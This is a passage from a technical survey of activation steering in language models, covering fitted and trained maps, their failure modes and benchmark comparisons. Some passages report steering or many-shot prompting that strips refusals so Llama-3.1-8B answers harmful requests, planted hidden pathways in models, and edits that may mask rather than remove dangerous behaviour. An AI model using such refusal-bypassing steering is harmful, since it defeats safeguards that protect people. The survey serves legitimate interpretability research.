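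The reading vector v can also fail by relying on a proxy. Suppose an instruction to flatter has the most influence on questions about the user's own work, and those questions are also the longest in the training data. A map can then use length to predict how far to move each state. Testing on held-out questions from the same collection will not reveal the mistake, but testing on short questions about the user's work will. A dataset for this test needs pairs in which question length and subject vary independently.

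Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make a more general argument that the output cannot identify a unique steering vector. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's output scores with respect to the hidden state. For small pushes, adding αv changes the scores by about αJv. If there is a vector v₀ with Jv₀ = 0, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv,

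so v and v + v₀ have the same effect. Any multiple of v₀ works too, which gives infinitely many equivalent vectors.

The proof assumes that the model is differentiable almost everywhere, that the prompts vary enough to reveal the trait, and that steering can affect the output. It also assumes that the rank of J is less than d, the number of coordinates, which is not guaranteed because a model has many more possible tokens than coordinates. J also depends on the prompt, so v and v + v₀ are equivalent on every prompt only if the same v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0 on all of them. The proof does not establish that such a vector exists. A weaker, approximate result is more plausible, in which many directions have little effect on most prompts.

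The experiments support the weaker claim that vectors perpendicular to v can change a model's output with little effect on ratings by automatic classifiers. The researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B on five traits, such as politeness, and added random unit vectors perpendicular to v. The classifiers rated the texts almost the same whether or not these vectors were added, with average differences of 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations. But when the added vectors were as long as v, they moved the next-token scores 54% to 105% as far as v had, so they were not in the null space of J.

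Venkatesh and Kurapath also divide this movement by the distance between the scores under v and under a random vector of the same length. The ratio was 0.67 to 0.73 in Qwen, which they take as evidence that perpendicular additions are less disruptive. But two perpendicular vectors of equal length are √2 times that length apart, so if every direction affected the scores equally, the ratio would be 1/√2, or about 0.71. The Qwen values are therefore about what one would expect without a null space. The paper's estimate of the null space's size doesn't resolve this either, because it was computed from how the hidden states vary, not from J.

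The argument also applies to maps. If J sends every column of N to zero, adding N(x − μ_s) to a map's output would leave the effect of small pushes unchanged but could make R² arbitrarily low. A poor fit therefore does not rule out effective steering. If the fit is perfect, however, so that T(x) = y, inserting T(x) has exactly the same effect as inserting the true target. Venkatesh and Kurapath accept that steering works but dispute the claim that a vector which steers a behaviour must be the model's representation of it.

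### Changed inputs during generation

A map fitted on unsteered runs receives different inputs once steering begins, because steering at earlier layers and tokens has altered the hidden states. In their paper on end-to-end learning, Rodríguez and colleagues say the mismatch between layers leads to "causal inconsistencies" and poor generalisation. Fitting the layers in sequence removes part of the mismatch, and training the maps jointly is another remedy. But both methods use fixed sentences, so they do not fit the maps to text that steering has changed.

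Feedback through the text can turn small pushes into large ones. As a rough model, let z be how far the incoming state lies from normal along one direction. A steering method changes this to az + p, where p is the constant part of the push. Suppose a fraction ρ of that deviation carries over to the next token, through the words and the stored states. Then

z_next = ρ(az + p).

With ρ = 0.9, a fixed vector (a = 1) produces a deviation that gradually rises to 9p. With a map that halves deviations (a = 0.5), the deviation levels off at about 1.6p. With a map that stretches them by a fifth (a = 1.2), it keeps growing because ρa = 1.08, which is greater than 1. Over a single token, the three methods may look almost the same. Real models are nonlinear and ρ is unknown, but the example shows why a test on stored text can miss a failure that appears after hundreds of tokens.

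Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*, found a large gap between two tests of the same intervention, a fixed vector rather than a map. For each of five reasoning models, they sampled four attempts at each of 512 mathematics problems. The vector is the difference between the mean state from attempts that reached the right answer within a token limit and the mean state from all other attempts. They scaled every state to length one before averaging, then scaled the difference to length one. To steer, they multiplied this vector by a coefficient α and by the length of the current state, and added the result at every predicted token.

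To choose α and the layer, they had the steered model complete truncated attempts from the second group. On DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, steering at the chosen setting raised the share of correct completions from 26.6% to 66.0%. They then applied the same vectors from the first token of each answer. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics competitions.

| Model | α | Without steering | Steered throughout |
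|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 0.30 | 67.6% | 25.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.30 | 40.4% | 13.8% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 0.10 | 64.1% | 62.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.05 | 63.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.05 | 62.3% | 62.4% |

In the first model, the same vector at the same layer and strength rescued many half-finished attempts but ruined complete ones. This may be because the vector points towards attempts that finish early. It might then help a model finish an attempt that has gone on too long, but cut the reasoning short when the vector is active from the start. Lu and colleagues do not test this.

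The collapse may have causes other than feedback. The two models that collapsed were steered at α = 0.30, and the others at strengths between 0.05 and 0.10, so the table can't show whether the model or the higher strength was responsible. The completion test also involved feedback, since it included up to 12,288 tokens of steered writing. It differed from the full test in its starting point, length limit and sampling temperature.

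A third result from the same paper is better evidence that the text matters. Lu and colleagues had an unsteered copy of the model write answers, computed the steered model's next-token probabilities on those answers, and trained the copy to match those probabilities. The copy's accuracy rose from 67.6% to 71.9%. The steered model therefore provided useful predictions on text that steering had not changed, even though its own answers were mostly wrong. The training limited how much any one token could contribute to the loss, which may have reduced the influence of some of the steered model's worst predictions.

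For a map that imitates an instruction, one can test whether steering has changed its inputs by recording the states it receives during steered generation and pairing them with true targets from the unsteered, instructed model. If the map's gain over δ drops sharply on these pairs, that suggests changed inputs are the problem, and refitting on the pairs may help. If the gain stays high but the writing deteriorates, something else is the cause. Running the same text through the model again without steering, as Berg and Kaiser did, then separates the influence of the words from that of the stored states.

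### Unnatural states

Even the best-fitting regression can predict states that the model never produces. Suppose that, for a given x, the target is −1 half the time and 1 the other half. The prediction with the lowest average squared error is 0, which never occurs. This averaging also makes the predicted states vary less than the real ones. With least squares, the variance of the predictions on the training data is R² times that of the targets, so at an R² of 0.65 the predictions have 81% of the targets' standard deviation.

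Stretching the predictions back to their natural spread would lower R² from 0.65 to 0.61. If the stretched map steers better with the same level of side effects, then the compression hurt steering, and choosing the map with the higher R² would have meant choosing the worse one.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example of ordinary values combining into an unusual state. If natural states fill a disc of radius 1, both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are natural. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. A map that treats each coordinate separately can likewise keep every coordinate within its normal range while producing an abnormal combination. Grant, Han and colleagues also found that three common kinds of intervention,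 including mean differences, moved states away from their natural distribution in real models.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, with probability one, steering produces a hidden state that no prompt produces exactly. "Non-surjective" means that the function from prompts to states does not reach every possible state. Intuitively, prompts of limited length can produce only finitely many of the infinitely many points in the space of hidden states. The states they produce are isolated points with no volume, so a random shift has zero probability of landing on one.

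A mean difference is computed from the model's own states rather than drawn at random, so Mishra and colleagues need a further argument. They write the distance between a steered state and a natural state as a real-analytic function of the model's weights. Unless such a function is zero everywhere, the set of points where it equals zero has no volume. They construct weights for which the distance is not zero, so an exact match has probability zero. Even a vector chosen to force a match at one token almost surely produces a mismatch at the next.

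The proof assumes smooth activation functions, randomly initialized weights trained for a finite number of steps, and exact arithmetic, so it does not cover rounding. It also applies only to added vectors, so a fitted map would need its own proof.

The theorem rules out only exact matches between steered and natural states, so it does not show that steering fails. It would apply equally to a random push one billionth of the usual length, which would have no noticeable effect. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close steered states come to natural ones. In their tests, steering against refusal produced states that no prompt can reach, yet it raised the share of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered from 40% to 100%, according to a check for refusal phrases.

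Mishra and colleagues also tried to imitate steering by putting up to 64 examples of harmful questions and answers in the prompt. In a small Llama model, enough examples overcame refusal, but the resulting states were farther from the steered states than the plain prompt's states were. Two interventions can therefore produce similar behaviour through very different states, which is another reason not to treat distance between states as a measure of effect.

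Whether an unnatural hidden state causes problems depends on how later layers process it. Grant and colleagues call a deviation harmless if it does not affect later computation, and pernicious if it activates pathways that natural states do not activate. Such a pathway can produce the desired answer in the experiment but an unexpected one in another context.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether one can tell when a successful intervention relies on a hidden pathway. They planted such pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all ordinary test prompts, and switching them off showed which interventions relied on them. In one task, the model had to choose "he" or "she" after a sentence about a king or queen. Among successful interventions on this task, two common measures of distance from natural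 states were worse than chance at identifying those that relied on a planted pathway, with an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46. Checking that a map's output lies near natural states is therefore not enough to show that the map works through the model's ordinary pathways.

Their alternative looks at the layers after the intervention.

1. Record the range of each later feed-forward unit in unsteered runs that give the same answer.
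2. Repeat the steered run, forcing every unit to stay within its range.
3. Measure how much of the answer margin disappears.

When individual units left their normal range, this test identified the hidden pathways with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00. It was much less reliable when every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal, with an AUROC of 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. Projecting the later states onto nearby natural ones before running the test improved most, but not all, of these results.

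The test found little sign of the problem in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, where at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on units outside their normal range. The share was about 30% for one optimised method on a grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B, but the researchers had barred that method from using the direction that normally carries the answer. Most steering maps have no such restriction, so 30% is not an estimate of how often they depend on out-of-range units. The test is most useful for maps at strengths above α = 1, which move the state past its predicted target.

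## Maps optimised through the rest of the model

A regression on stored states never runs the layers above the map, so it can't give more weight to the directions that affect the output most. The alternative is to train the map inside the model. Training usually starts from a map that changes nothing (A = I, b = 0) and repeats four steps.

1. Run a training text through the model, replacing the state h at the chosen layer with h' = Ah + b.
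2. Let the later layers process the edited states, and compute a loss from what comes out, such as how improbable the desired words were.
3. Work backwards through those layers to get g, the gradient of the loss with respect to h', at every edited token.
4. Change A and b slightly to lower the loss, leaving the model's own weights alone.

For one token with hidden state h, let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the map's output, Ah + b. The gradient is then g for the constant b and ghᵀ for the matrix A. Each step therefore moves the map's output only along directions that change the loss, whereas a regression reduces errors in every direction. But each step requires a forward and a backward pass through the model, and there is usually no exact formula for the best map.

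An early version trained only a constant vector. *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022) trains a separate vector z for each sentence to maximise the log-probability that a frozen GPT-2 assigns to that sentence, which is the sum of log p(x_t | x_{<t}, z) over its tokens. This objective does not require z to resemble a difference between states that the model normally produces.

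### A matrix on the final state

LM-Steer trains a matrix at the very end of the model. A language model scores each possible next token v by the product c·e_v, where c is the final hidden state and e_v is the token's output embedding. Han, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, replace every e_v with (I + εW)e_v, where W is a learned matrix and ε sets the strength. The new score is

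c·(I + εW)e_v = ((I + εWᵀ)c)·e_v,

so changing the embeddings is equivalent to applying the linear map A = I + εWᵀ to the final state. Training raises the probability of texts with the desired style under +ε and of texts with the opposite style under −ε. For GPT-2 large, W has 0.2% as many parameters as the model.

LM-Steer changes token v's score by εc·We_v, which depends on the context, whereas adding a constant vector to c shifts each token's score by the same amount in every context. LM-Steer could therefore make "shoot" less likely after a threat but not after a sentence about a camera. Han and colleagues also claim that the matrix can express any shift in the output distribution. This holds only under restrictive assumptions, because in any one context the changes in score are a linear function of the embeddings, and GPT-2 has far more tokens than embedding coordinates.

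Han and colleagues also trained one fixed score offset per token to test whether the context matters. The offset acts much like a trained constant vector, and it is a useful control because both it and the linear map are trained using the model's output. The table compares the two on GPT-2 large.

| Measure | Fixed offsets | LM-Steer |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxification, average of each prompt's highest toxicity score | 0.270 | 0.249 |
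| Detoxification, probability of toxic text | 0.154 | 0.089 |
| Detoxification, perplexity | 18.3 | 28.3 |
| Steering towards positive text, share positive after negative prompts | 25.6% | 41.2% |
| Steering towards positive text, perplexity | 99.5 | 41.2 |
| Steering towards negative text, share positive after positive prompts | 73.7% | 54.8% |
| Steering towards negative text, perplexity | 51.0 | 57.7 |

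The clearest evidence for the matrix comes from steering towards positive text, where it had a stronger effect than the offsets and produced more fluent text. In detoxification it reduced toxicity more than the offsets did but made the text less fluent, so a stronger setting of the offsets might have matched it. The benefit was also smaller in human ratings than in automatic scores. Four students compared the toxicity of detoxified text and unsteered GPT-2 text. They judged 56.5% of the comparisons a tie, and preferred LM-Steer in 24.5% and GPT-2 in 19%.

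### Overwriting a few coordinates

Representation finetuning, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains maps in the middle of the model. Its low-rank version is

h' = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh).

Here R has r rows, which are perpendicular directions of length one, W is another matrix of the same shape, and b has r numbers. Multiplying both sides by R shows what the formula does. Because RRᵀ = I,

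Rh' = Rh + Wh + b − Rh = Wh + b.

The map computes r new values from the whole state and writes them over the state's components along the r directions in R. The part of the state perpendicular to those directions doesn't change. For example, with R = (1, 0), W = (0, 1) and b = 2, the state (1, 3) becomes (5, 3).

In the notation used for fitted maps, A − I = Rᵀ(W − R), which has rank at most r, and the constant vector is Rᵀb. Reduced-rank regression gives a similar map, but its constant δ can point in any direction, whereas Rᵀb must lie in the span of the r rows of R. The two methods differ more in how they choose their r directions. Regression takes the directions along which it can predict the most variance in the stored states. Representation finetuning trains R, W and b together to minimise −Σ log p(answer token) on example prompts with desired answers.

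This loss needs only example text, not paired states. But training can lower the loss by making the model reproduce anything the example answers have in common, including their length, subject and format. A map trained on a few dozen examples may therefore produce these features as well as the intended behaviour.

### All layers at once

Rodríguez and colleagues train LinEAS end to end by comparing distributions of hidden states rather than by imitating text. LinEAS uses the same kind of map as Linear-AcT, T_ℓ(h) = ω_ℓ ⊙ h + b_ℓ, where ⊙ denotes coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication, but trains the maps at all layers together.

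1. Run the target sentences through the unsteered model and store their states at all steered layers.
2. Run the source sentences with all the current maps active.
3. For each coordinate at each layer, match source and target values by rank, as Linear-AcT does, and average the squared differences.
4. Add these averages over all coordinates and layers, and adjust all the maps together to reduce the total.

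When only one layer is steered, Linear-AcT's formula already minimises this loss, so any benefit of joint training must come from interactions between layers. Joint training can worsen the match at an early layer to improve it at a later one. The loss is computed only on hidden states, so LinEAS accounts for how later layers transform an edit but not for the text the model generates.

Rodríguez and colleagues trained all methods in the next table on 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. Each cell gives the share of toxic answers to 2,546 prompts from a demanding toxicity test, followed by accuracy on MMLU, both averaged over four runs.

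| Steering | Qwen-1.5B | Gemma2-2B | DeepSeek-7B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1% / 61.0% | 13.4% / 53.0% | 18.6% / 48.3% | 25.2% / 74.3% |
| Mean difference, middle layer | 23.3% / 60.5% | 14.0% / 51.5% | 19.1% / 44.8% | 22.3% / 73.5% |
| Mean difference, all layers | 5.8% / 37.7% | 2.4% / 26.9% | 0.3% / 23.1% | 9.3% / 48.6% |
| Linear-AcT | 13.9% / 60.1% | 7.8% / 52.4% | 11.1% / 47.7% | 16.0% / 73.6% |
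| LinEAS | 12.7% / 60.0% | 4.0% / 52.2% | 12.1% / 48.1% | 15.4% / 73.6% |

Joint training clearly beat separate fitting only on Gemma, where it roughly halved the share of toxic answers. The improvements on the two Qwen models were smaller than the variation between runs, and Linear-AcT did slightly better on DeepSeek. The researchers reported each method at the type of layer where it worked best, which on Gemma was the normalised layer outputs for LinEAS and the attention output for Linear-AcT. Linear-AcT had already worked well on Gemma's normalised outputs in their earlier experiments, so the difference in layer may explain part of the gain. Training took 564 seconds for LinEAS and 16 for Linear-AcT.

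The researchers tested the mean difference only at α = 1. At one layer it did almost nothing, and at all layers it lowered two models' MMLU accuracy to nearly 25%, the level expected from guessing. An intermediate strength or a few selected layers might have worked. The researchers did tune the strength of another fixed vector, derived from a linear classifier. On Gemma, it reduced the toxic share to 7.2% with almost no loss on MMLU, slightly better than Linear-AcT, but it did worse than Linear-AcT on the other three models. The comparison also lacks a version of LinEAS with all multipliers ω fixed at 1. That version, a jointly trained constant shift, would show whether LinEAS benefits from its matrices or only from better training.

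Representation finetuning suffered more from the small sample, raising DeepSeek's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 8.5 to 51.6. On Qwen-7B, a sparse version of LinEAS, with a penalty that left only about 1% of the coordinates steered, kept the reduction in toxicity and improved both perplexity and MMLU. Training for 10,000 steps instead of 1,000 gradually damaged the model's general performance.

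Joint training helped much more when Rodríguez and colleagues combined two maps in Gemma2-2B. They trained maps for five concepts, including football and night, on 50 sentences per concept and 50 generic ones, then applied two maps in succession. Single Linear-AcT maps produced their concept in 82% of sentences and single LinEAS maps in 73%. With two maps, both concepts appeared in 1.3% of sentences with Linear-AcT, 16% with LinEAS and 19% with sparse LinEAS. Asking for both concepts in the prompt achieved 17%. One possible reason for the difficulty is visible in the formula for each coordinate,

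T₂(T₁(h)) = ω₂ω₁h + ω₂b₁ + b₂.

The second map multiplies the first map's shift b₁ by ω₂, so it weakens the first concept wherever ω₂ is small. Mean differences add together, so they might be easier to combine, but the researchers did not include them in this test.

### The Jacobian as a linear map

For small pushes, a single matrix can approximate the later layers. Let F be the computation from one layer to a later one. Then

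F(x + v) ≈ F(x) + Jv,

where the Jacobian J contains the derivative of every later coordinate with respect to every earlier one. A ridge map between the same two layers averages over many tokens, while J describes the model near one particular state.

One way to find a steering vector is to look for the unit vector v that makes Jv longest. This is J's first right singular vector, and power iteration finds it without computing the whole matrix. The method starts from a random v, then repeatedly replaces v with JᵀJv and rescales the result to length one. Ignoring the rescaling, if J triples the first coordinate and leaves the second alone, the direction (1, 1) becomes (9, 1) after one step and (81, 1) after two. Repeating the search among perpendicular directions gives further vectors. The calculation doesn't use a description of the desired behaviour, so the experimenter must try several vectors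 and their negatives to see what each does.

Ayyub and Strand call the method Power Steering in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*. It finds the leading vectors for a pair of layers in about 15 forward passes, so searching every pair in a model is practical. They compared it with contrastive activation addition and MELBO on Qwen3-14B, using seven of Anthropic's multiple-choice datasets on advanced AI risks. MELBO uses nonlinear optimisation to find a change to an early layer that has a large effect on a later one. Power Steering and MELBO both steered more strongly than contrastive activation addition, and their vectors transferred better from one dataset to another.

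Power Steering performed almost as well as MELBO on the score difference between the two answers at the first token, but MELBO had a modest advantage when a language model judged full generated answers. The linear approximation may therefore predict the immediate effect of a push better than its effect over a whole answer.

The advantage over the mean difference should be checked with the vectors scaled to cause equal side effects. A leading singular vector is by definition the direction with the largest total effect on the later layer, wanted or not, so at the same length it may well disturb unrelated text more than δ does. Power Steering also produces several candidate vectors per pair of layers, so the experimenter should choose among them using prompts that are not in the final test.

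Ayyub and Strand found that the method works best on prompts where the model could plausibly respond in more than one way, such as requests it might refuse. The vectors they obtained from a single prompt asking for a phishing email also stopped the model from refusing some other kinds of harmful request.

One can instead use the Jacobian to steer towards a particular word. Murphy and Brostow tested this within single models before transferring their word vectors to other models. They steered 19 language models towards 300 words, adding each word's vector about halfway through the model. In 18 of the models, the intended word then scored highest among 1,500 candidates for 92% to 100% of the words. The linear approximation also predicted side effects on the other words, with a mean rank correlation of 0.70, compared with at most 0.04 after shuffling the words. Its predictions are therefore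 informative, though far from exact, at strengths large enough to change the next word.

A Jacobian can also serve as a map that depends on the input. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) computes a Jacobian for the phrase "The Golden Gate", holding factors such as attention weights constant at their values for that phrase. It then multiplies this matrix by the embeddings of a new prompt and adds a scaled copy of the result to the new prompt's hidden state. The model continues the prompt by writing about the Golden Gate Bridge, even where the subject hardly fits.

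### Effects that the model does not produce itself

Success with a trained intervention shows that the edited state can change the output. It doesn't show that the model normally uses that state in the same way. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, study this problem with distributed alignment search, the method on which representation finetuning builds. It uses two prompts that differ in one respect, such as a positive and a negative film review. Let x be a hidden state from the first prompt and y the state at the same place in the second. The method learns a direction d of length one and replaces x with

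x + (d·(y − x))d.

This gives x the same component along d as y and leaves the rest of x unchanged. Training adjusts d to make the second prompt's answer as likely as possible. The untrained baseline inserts all of y, as the patching test for a perfect map does.

Copying one component of a hidden state often changes the model's answer more than copying the whole state. Both methods have been scored on CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 language tasks. Distributed alignment search, which learns the component to copy, scored a median of 2.1 to 3.1 times as high as the untrained baseline, which copies the whole state, depending on the size of the model.

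Tanyel and Ayvaz explain the excess with first-order algebra. If g is now the gradient of the answer margin, replacing x with y changes the margin by g·(y − x), and copying only the component along d changes it by (g·d)(d·(y − x)). Over a full set of perpendicular directions, these partial changes add up to the full change, so one direction can exceed the full change only if the others together shift the margin the opposite way.

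Suppose y − x = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1). Inserting y changes the margin by 1. The direction halfway between these two vectors changes it by 1.21, and the perpendicular direction changes it by −0.21. Copying along the halfway direction also moves the state by 0.35 in the second coordinate, which is the same in both prompts. The extra effect comes from this movement, which the real change of prompt never causes. In general, if θ is the angle between g and y − x, the best direction exceeds the whole by a factor of

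½(1 + 1/cos θ).

Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the corresponding angle between average vectors at the last layer for tasks with two possible answers. The median was 79.7°, which gives a factor of about 3.3.

Whether training finds such a direction depends on the loss. Across 14 models and 90 tasks, the researchers trained directions at the final state of the last token, where inserting y reproduces the second prompt's output exactly. Directions trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for making an answer likely, had a larger effect than the whole state in 1,103 of 1,168 cases. The median effect ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 times the whole-state effect, depending on the model. When the researchers started from the same initial directions but used a squared error aimed at the whole-state effect, the result was typically within 3% of that effect.

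They found the same pattern inside six small models, where the trained direction had a significantly larger effect than the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, it changed the output, usually only slightly, even though inserting the whole state had no significant positive effect, alone or together with another part of the sentence. Much of the trained direction's excess effect over the whole state came from changes in how strongly later tokens attend to the edited one. Holding attention weights fixed removed 58% of the total excess but only 10% of the whole-state effect.

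Tanyel and Ayvaz also rebuilt CausalGym's charts of effects by layer and sentence region for six models. In the regions where distributed alignment search scored best, the amount by which its effect exceeded the whole-state effect accounted for the entire gap between the two methods' scores. Its lead in the benchmark therefore does not show that it locates grammatical features more accurately.

The mean difference did not have this problem. Excluding one set of tasks where its definition does not fit, its total effect was 0.88 times that of the whole state, and the average gradient's was 0.93 times. The untrained direction halfway between the two had 2.11 times the effect of the whole state. The choice of direction alone can therefore produce an effect larger than the whole state's, and training on the output tends to select such directions.

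### Interpretation and control

The excess matters when a researcher wants to conclude that a model stores a behaviour in a certain direction or uses it at a certain layer. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the trained effect beside the effect of inserting the whole state at the same place. If inserting the whole state has no effect, success with a trained direction is not evidence that the model uses that place. This baseline can miss effects spread over several tokens, so it is also useful to patch more positions.

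The same comparison would help with trained maps, but the size of the excess may be very different. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, and copied components between paired prompts instead of steering free text. Their edits are never longer than y − x, whereas a steering map can also get a larger effect by making longer edits, as Shih's very long steering vectors did.

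An excess does no harm by itself if the goal is only to control the model. Someone who wants a model to answer in French or write less toxic text can measure the intended change, fluency and side effects on new prompts. If a trained map does well on all of these, it does not matter whether the model would have produced the same change through the same states.

The distinction can matter for control when the aim is to remove a dangerous behaviour. Tanyel and Ayvaz warn that a trained edit might suppress the behaviour through a pathway the model does not normally use and leave the original pathway intact. The steered model could then pass the usual tests but show the behaviour again on prompts where the edit works less well. They did not test this for steering. One could test it by training a map to suppress a behaviour on some kinds of prompt, then searching for other prompts that still produce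 it while the map is active.

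## Learned maps and mean differences on common benchmarks

Researchers who propose a map usually compare it with the mean difference themselves, choosing the tasks and how carefully to tune each method. A shared benchmark fixes the examples, prompts and scoring in advance, but some bias can remain because the people who build it may also enter their own method.

### AxBench

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested whether steering could make Gemma-2 models include a given concept in their answers to ordinary requests. They took 500 concepts from automatically written descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features. For each concept, the training data were 72 answers with the concept, written by GPT-4o-mini, and 72 without it, written by the Gemma model itself in response to other instructions.

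The steered model then answers ten new instructions. A judge model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency).

Scores of 1, 2 and 2 give an overall score of 1.5. If any of the three is 0, the overall score is 0, so a fluent and relevant answer that lacks the concept gets 0. An average overall score of 0.3 could mean that one answer in five scores 1.5 and the rest score 0.

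For each concept, Wu and colleagues chose the best of 14 steering strengths on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half. Prompting and finetuning have no strength to tune.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| Low-rank representation finetuning (LoReFT) | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.741 |
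| Finetuning all weights | 0.637 | 0.714 | not tested | not tested | 0.676 |
| Low-rank changes to the weights (LoRA) | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 |
| Rank-one representation finetuning (ReFT-r1) | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe direction | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.098 |

Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1 in AxBench and LoReFT a year earlier, so AxBench is not an independent test of either method.

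Despite its name, ReFT-r1 steers with a fixed vector. During training, it scales the vector by how strongly a text's hidden states align with it. At test time, it adds the same multiple of the vector to every state, as mean-difference steering does. Its higher score therefore shows that a trained direction can beat δ, but not that a state-dependent intervention can. Of the steering methods in the table, only LoReFT applies a learned map to the states.

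The training data also put the mean difference at a disadvantage. GPT-4o-mini wrote one group of answers and Gemma the other, in response to different instructions, so δ includes differences in style and subject that are unrelated to the concept.

The benchmark gives further evidence that a method can detect a concept well without steering it well. The mean difference, the linear probe and ReFT-r1 detected concepts almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.942, 0.940 and 0.938, but their steering scores were 0.239, 0.098 and 0.543.

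### An independent rerun with more side effects

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reran the comparison in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* with 23 methods and cleaner training data, in which DeepSeek-V3.2 answered each instruction twice, once with the concept and once without it. They developed none of the methods in the next table, which shows changes in scores relative to unsteered Gemma-2-2B on 50 concepts. Each score is on a scale from 0 to 2. The last column shows how much of the improvement in the overall score remained when the prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English.

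| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Improvement kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| LoReFT, four layers | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 79% |
| Token-specific strength, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| Token-specific strength, one layer | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 82% |
| Fixed vector trained on example answers | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 57% |
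| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 66% |
| Mean difference | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

Even with better data, the mean difference had the smallest effect. LoReFT's effect was almost four times as large, and it reduced fluency much less but relevance more. However, LoReFT changed the states at four layers and the mean difference at only one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the matrix.

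The single-layer methods give a better idea of what state-dependence adds. Heyman and Vandeputte's token-specific strength raised the concept score only slightly more than a trained fixed vector did and damaged the English text slightly more, but it kept more of its improvement in other languages. The trained vector had averaged just 0.026 in the original AxBench run. Its much better result here suggests that the earlier failure came from how Wu and colleagues trained or scaled it, not from a limit on what fixed vectors can do.

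The mean difference added the concept about equally well in all five languages, but it reduced fluency by 0.58 in the others, compared with 0.26 in English. LoReFT kept a larger share of its improvement than the mean difference did, even though a map with more parameters might be expected to generalise worse.

Yang and colleagues chose the strength that gave each method its best overall score, so the rows are not matched for side effects. They also plotted the concept score at every strength against the average of eleven side-effect measures, including mathematics, factual knowledge, social bias and refusal. Methods trained by gradient descent generally had better trade-offs than methods without such training, including the mean difference. No steering method had a higher concept score than prompting without also causing more side effects. This result barely depended on weighting the eleven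 measures equally. It held in more than 99.8% of one million weightings drawn uniformly at random.

The three judge scores have limited precision. Yang and colleagues report that five people each rated 30 answers in AxBench's human check. The judge's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.58, and the people's ratings correlated with one another at 0.57.

### Linear-AcT on AxBench

*Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method, FLAS, with Linear-AcT, the diagonal map of Rodríguez and colleagues. FLAS trains a small network that takes a description of the concept as input and moves the hidden states in three steps. Each step depends on the current state and on earlier tokens, so the whole change is nonlinear.

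The Linear-AcT map was fitted using the 72 positive and 72 negative examples for each concept, with hidden states averaged over each answer's tokens. The strength was chosen from 11 values between 0.2 and 4 using five instructions per concept.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear-AcT, layer 20 | 0.144 | 0.270 |
| Linear-AcT, all layers | 0.187 | 0.161 |
| Mean difference, layer 20 | 0.178 | 0.322 |
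| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| FLAS, layer 20 | 1.025 | 1.185 |

At the same layer, the diagonal map scored slightly below the mean difference on both models, by 0.03 and 0.05. These gaps are not very reliable, because Jin and colleagues copied the mean difference's scores from AxBench, which used 500 concepts and answers of up to 128 tokens. Their own standard evaluation uses 100 concepts and answers of up to 256 tokens. They had little reason to tune a competing method as carefully as its inventors would, but also no obvious reason to favor Linear-AcT or the mean difference over the other.

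Steering every layer helped the smaller model and hurt the larger one. The paper does not report whether the maps were fitted in sequence. If they were all fitted on unsteered runs, the repeated interventions may have overshot the target in the larger model.

FLAS's high score shows that state-dependent changes can work well, but FLAS was trained far more than any of the linear maps. Its network has 97.6 million trainable parameters for the smaller model and was trained on about 16,000 concepts. On concepts outside the training set, it outperformed prompting only once that set reached somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 concepts. In Yang's independent test, FLAS raised the concept score by 1.06 in English but by only 0.47 in the other languages, and it reduced relevance in English more than any method in the table above.

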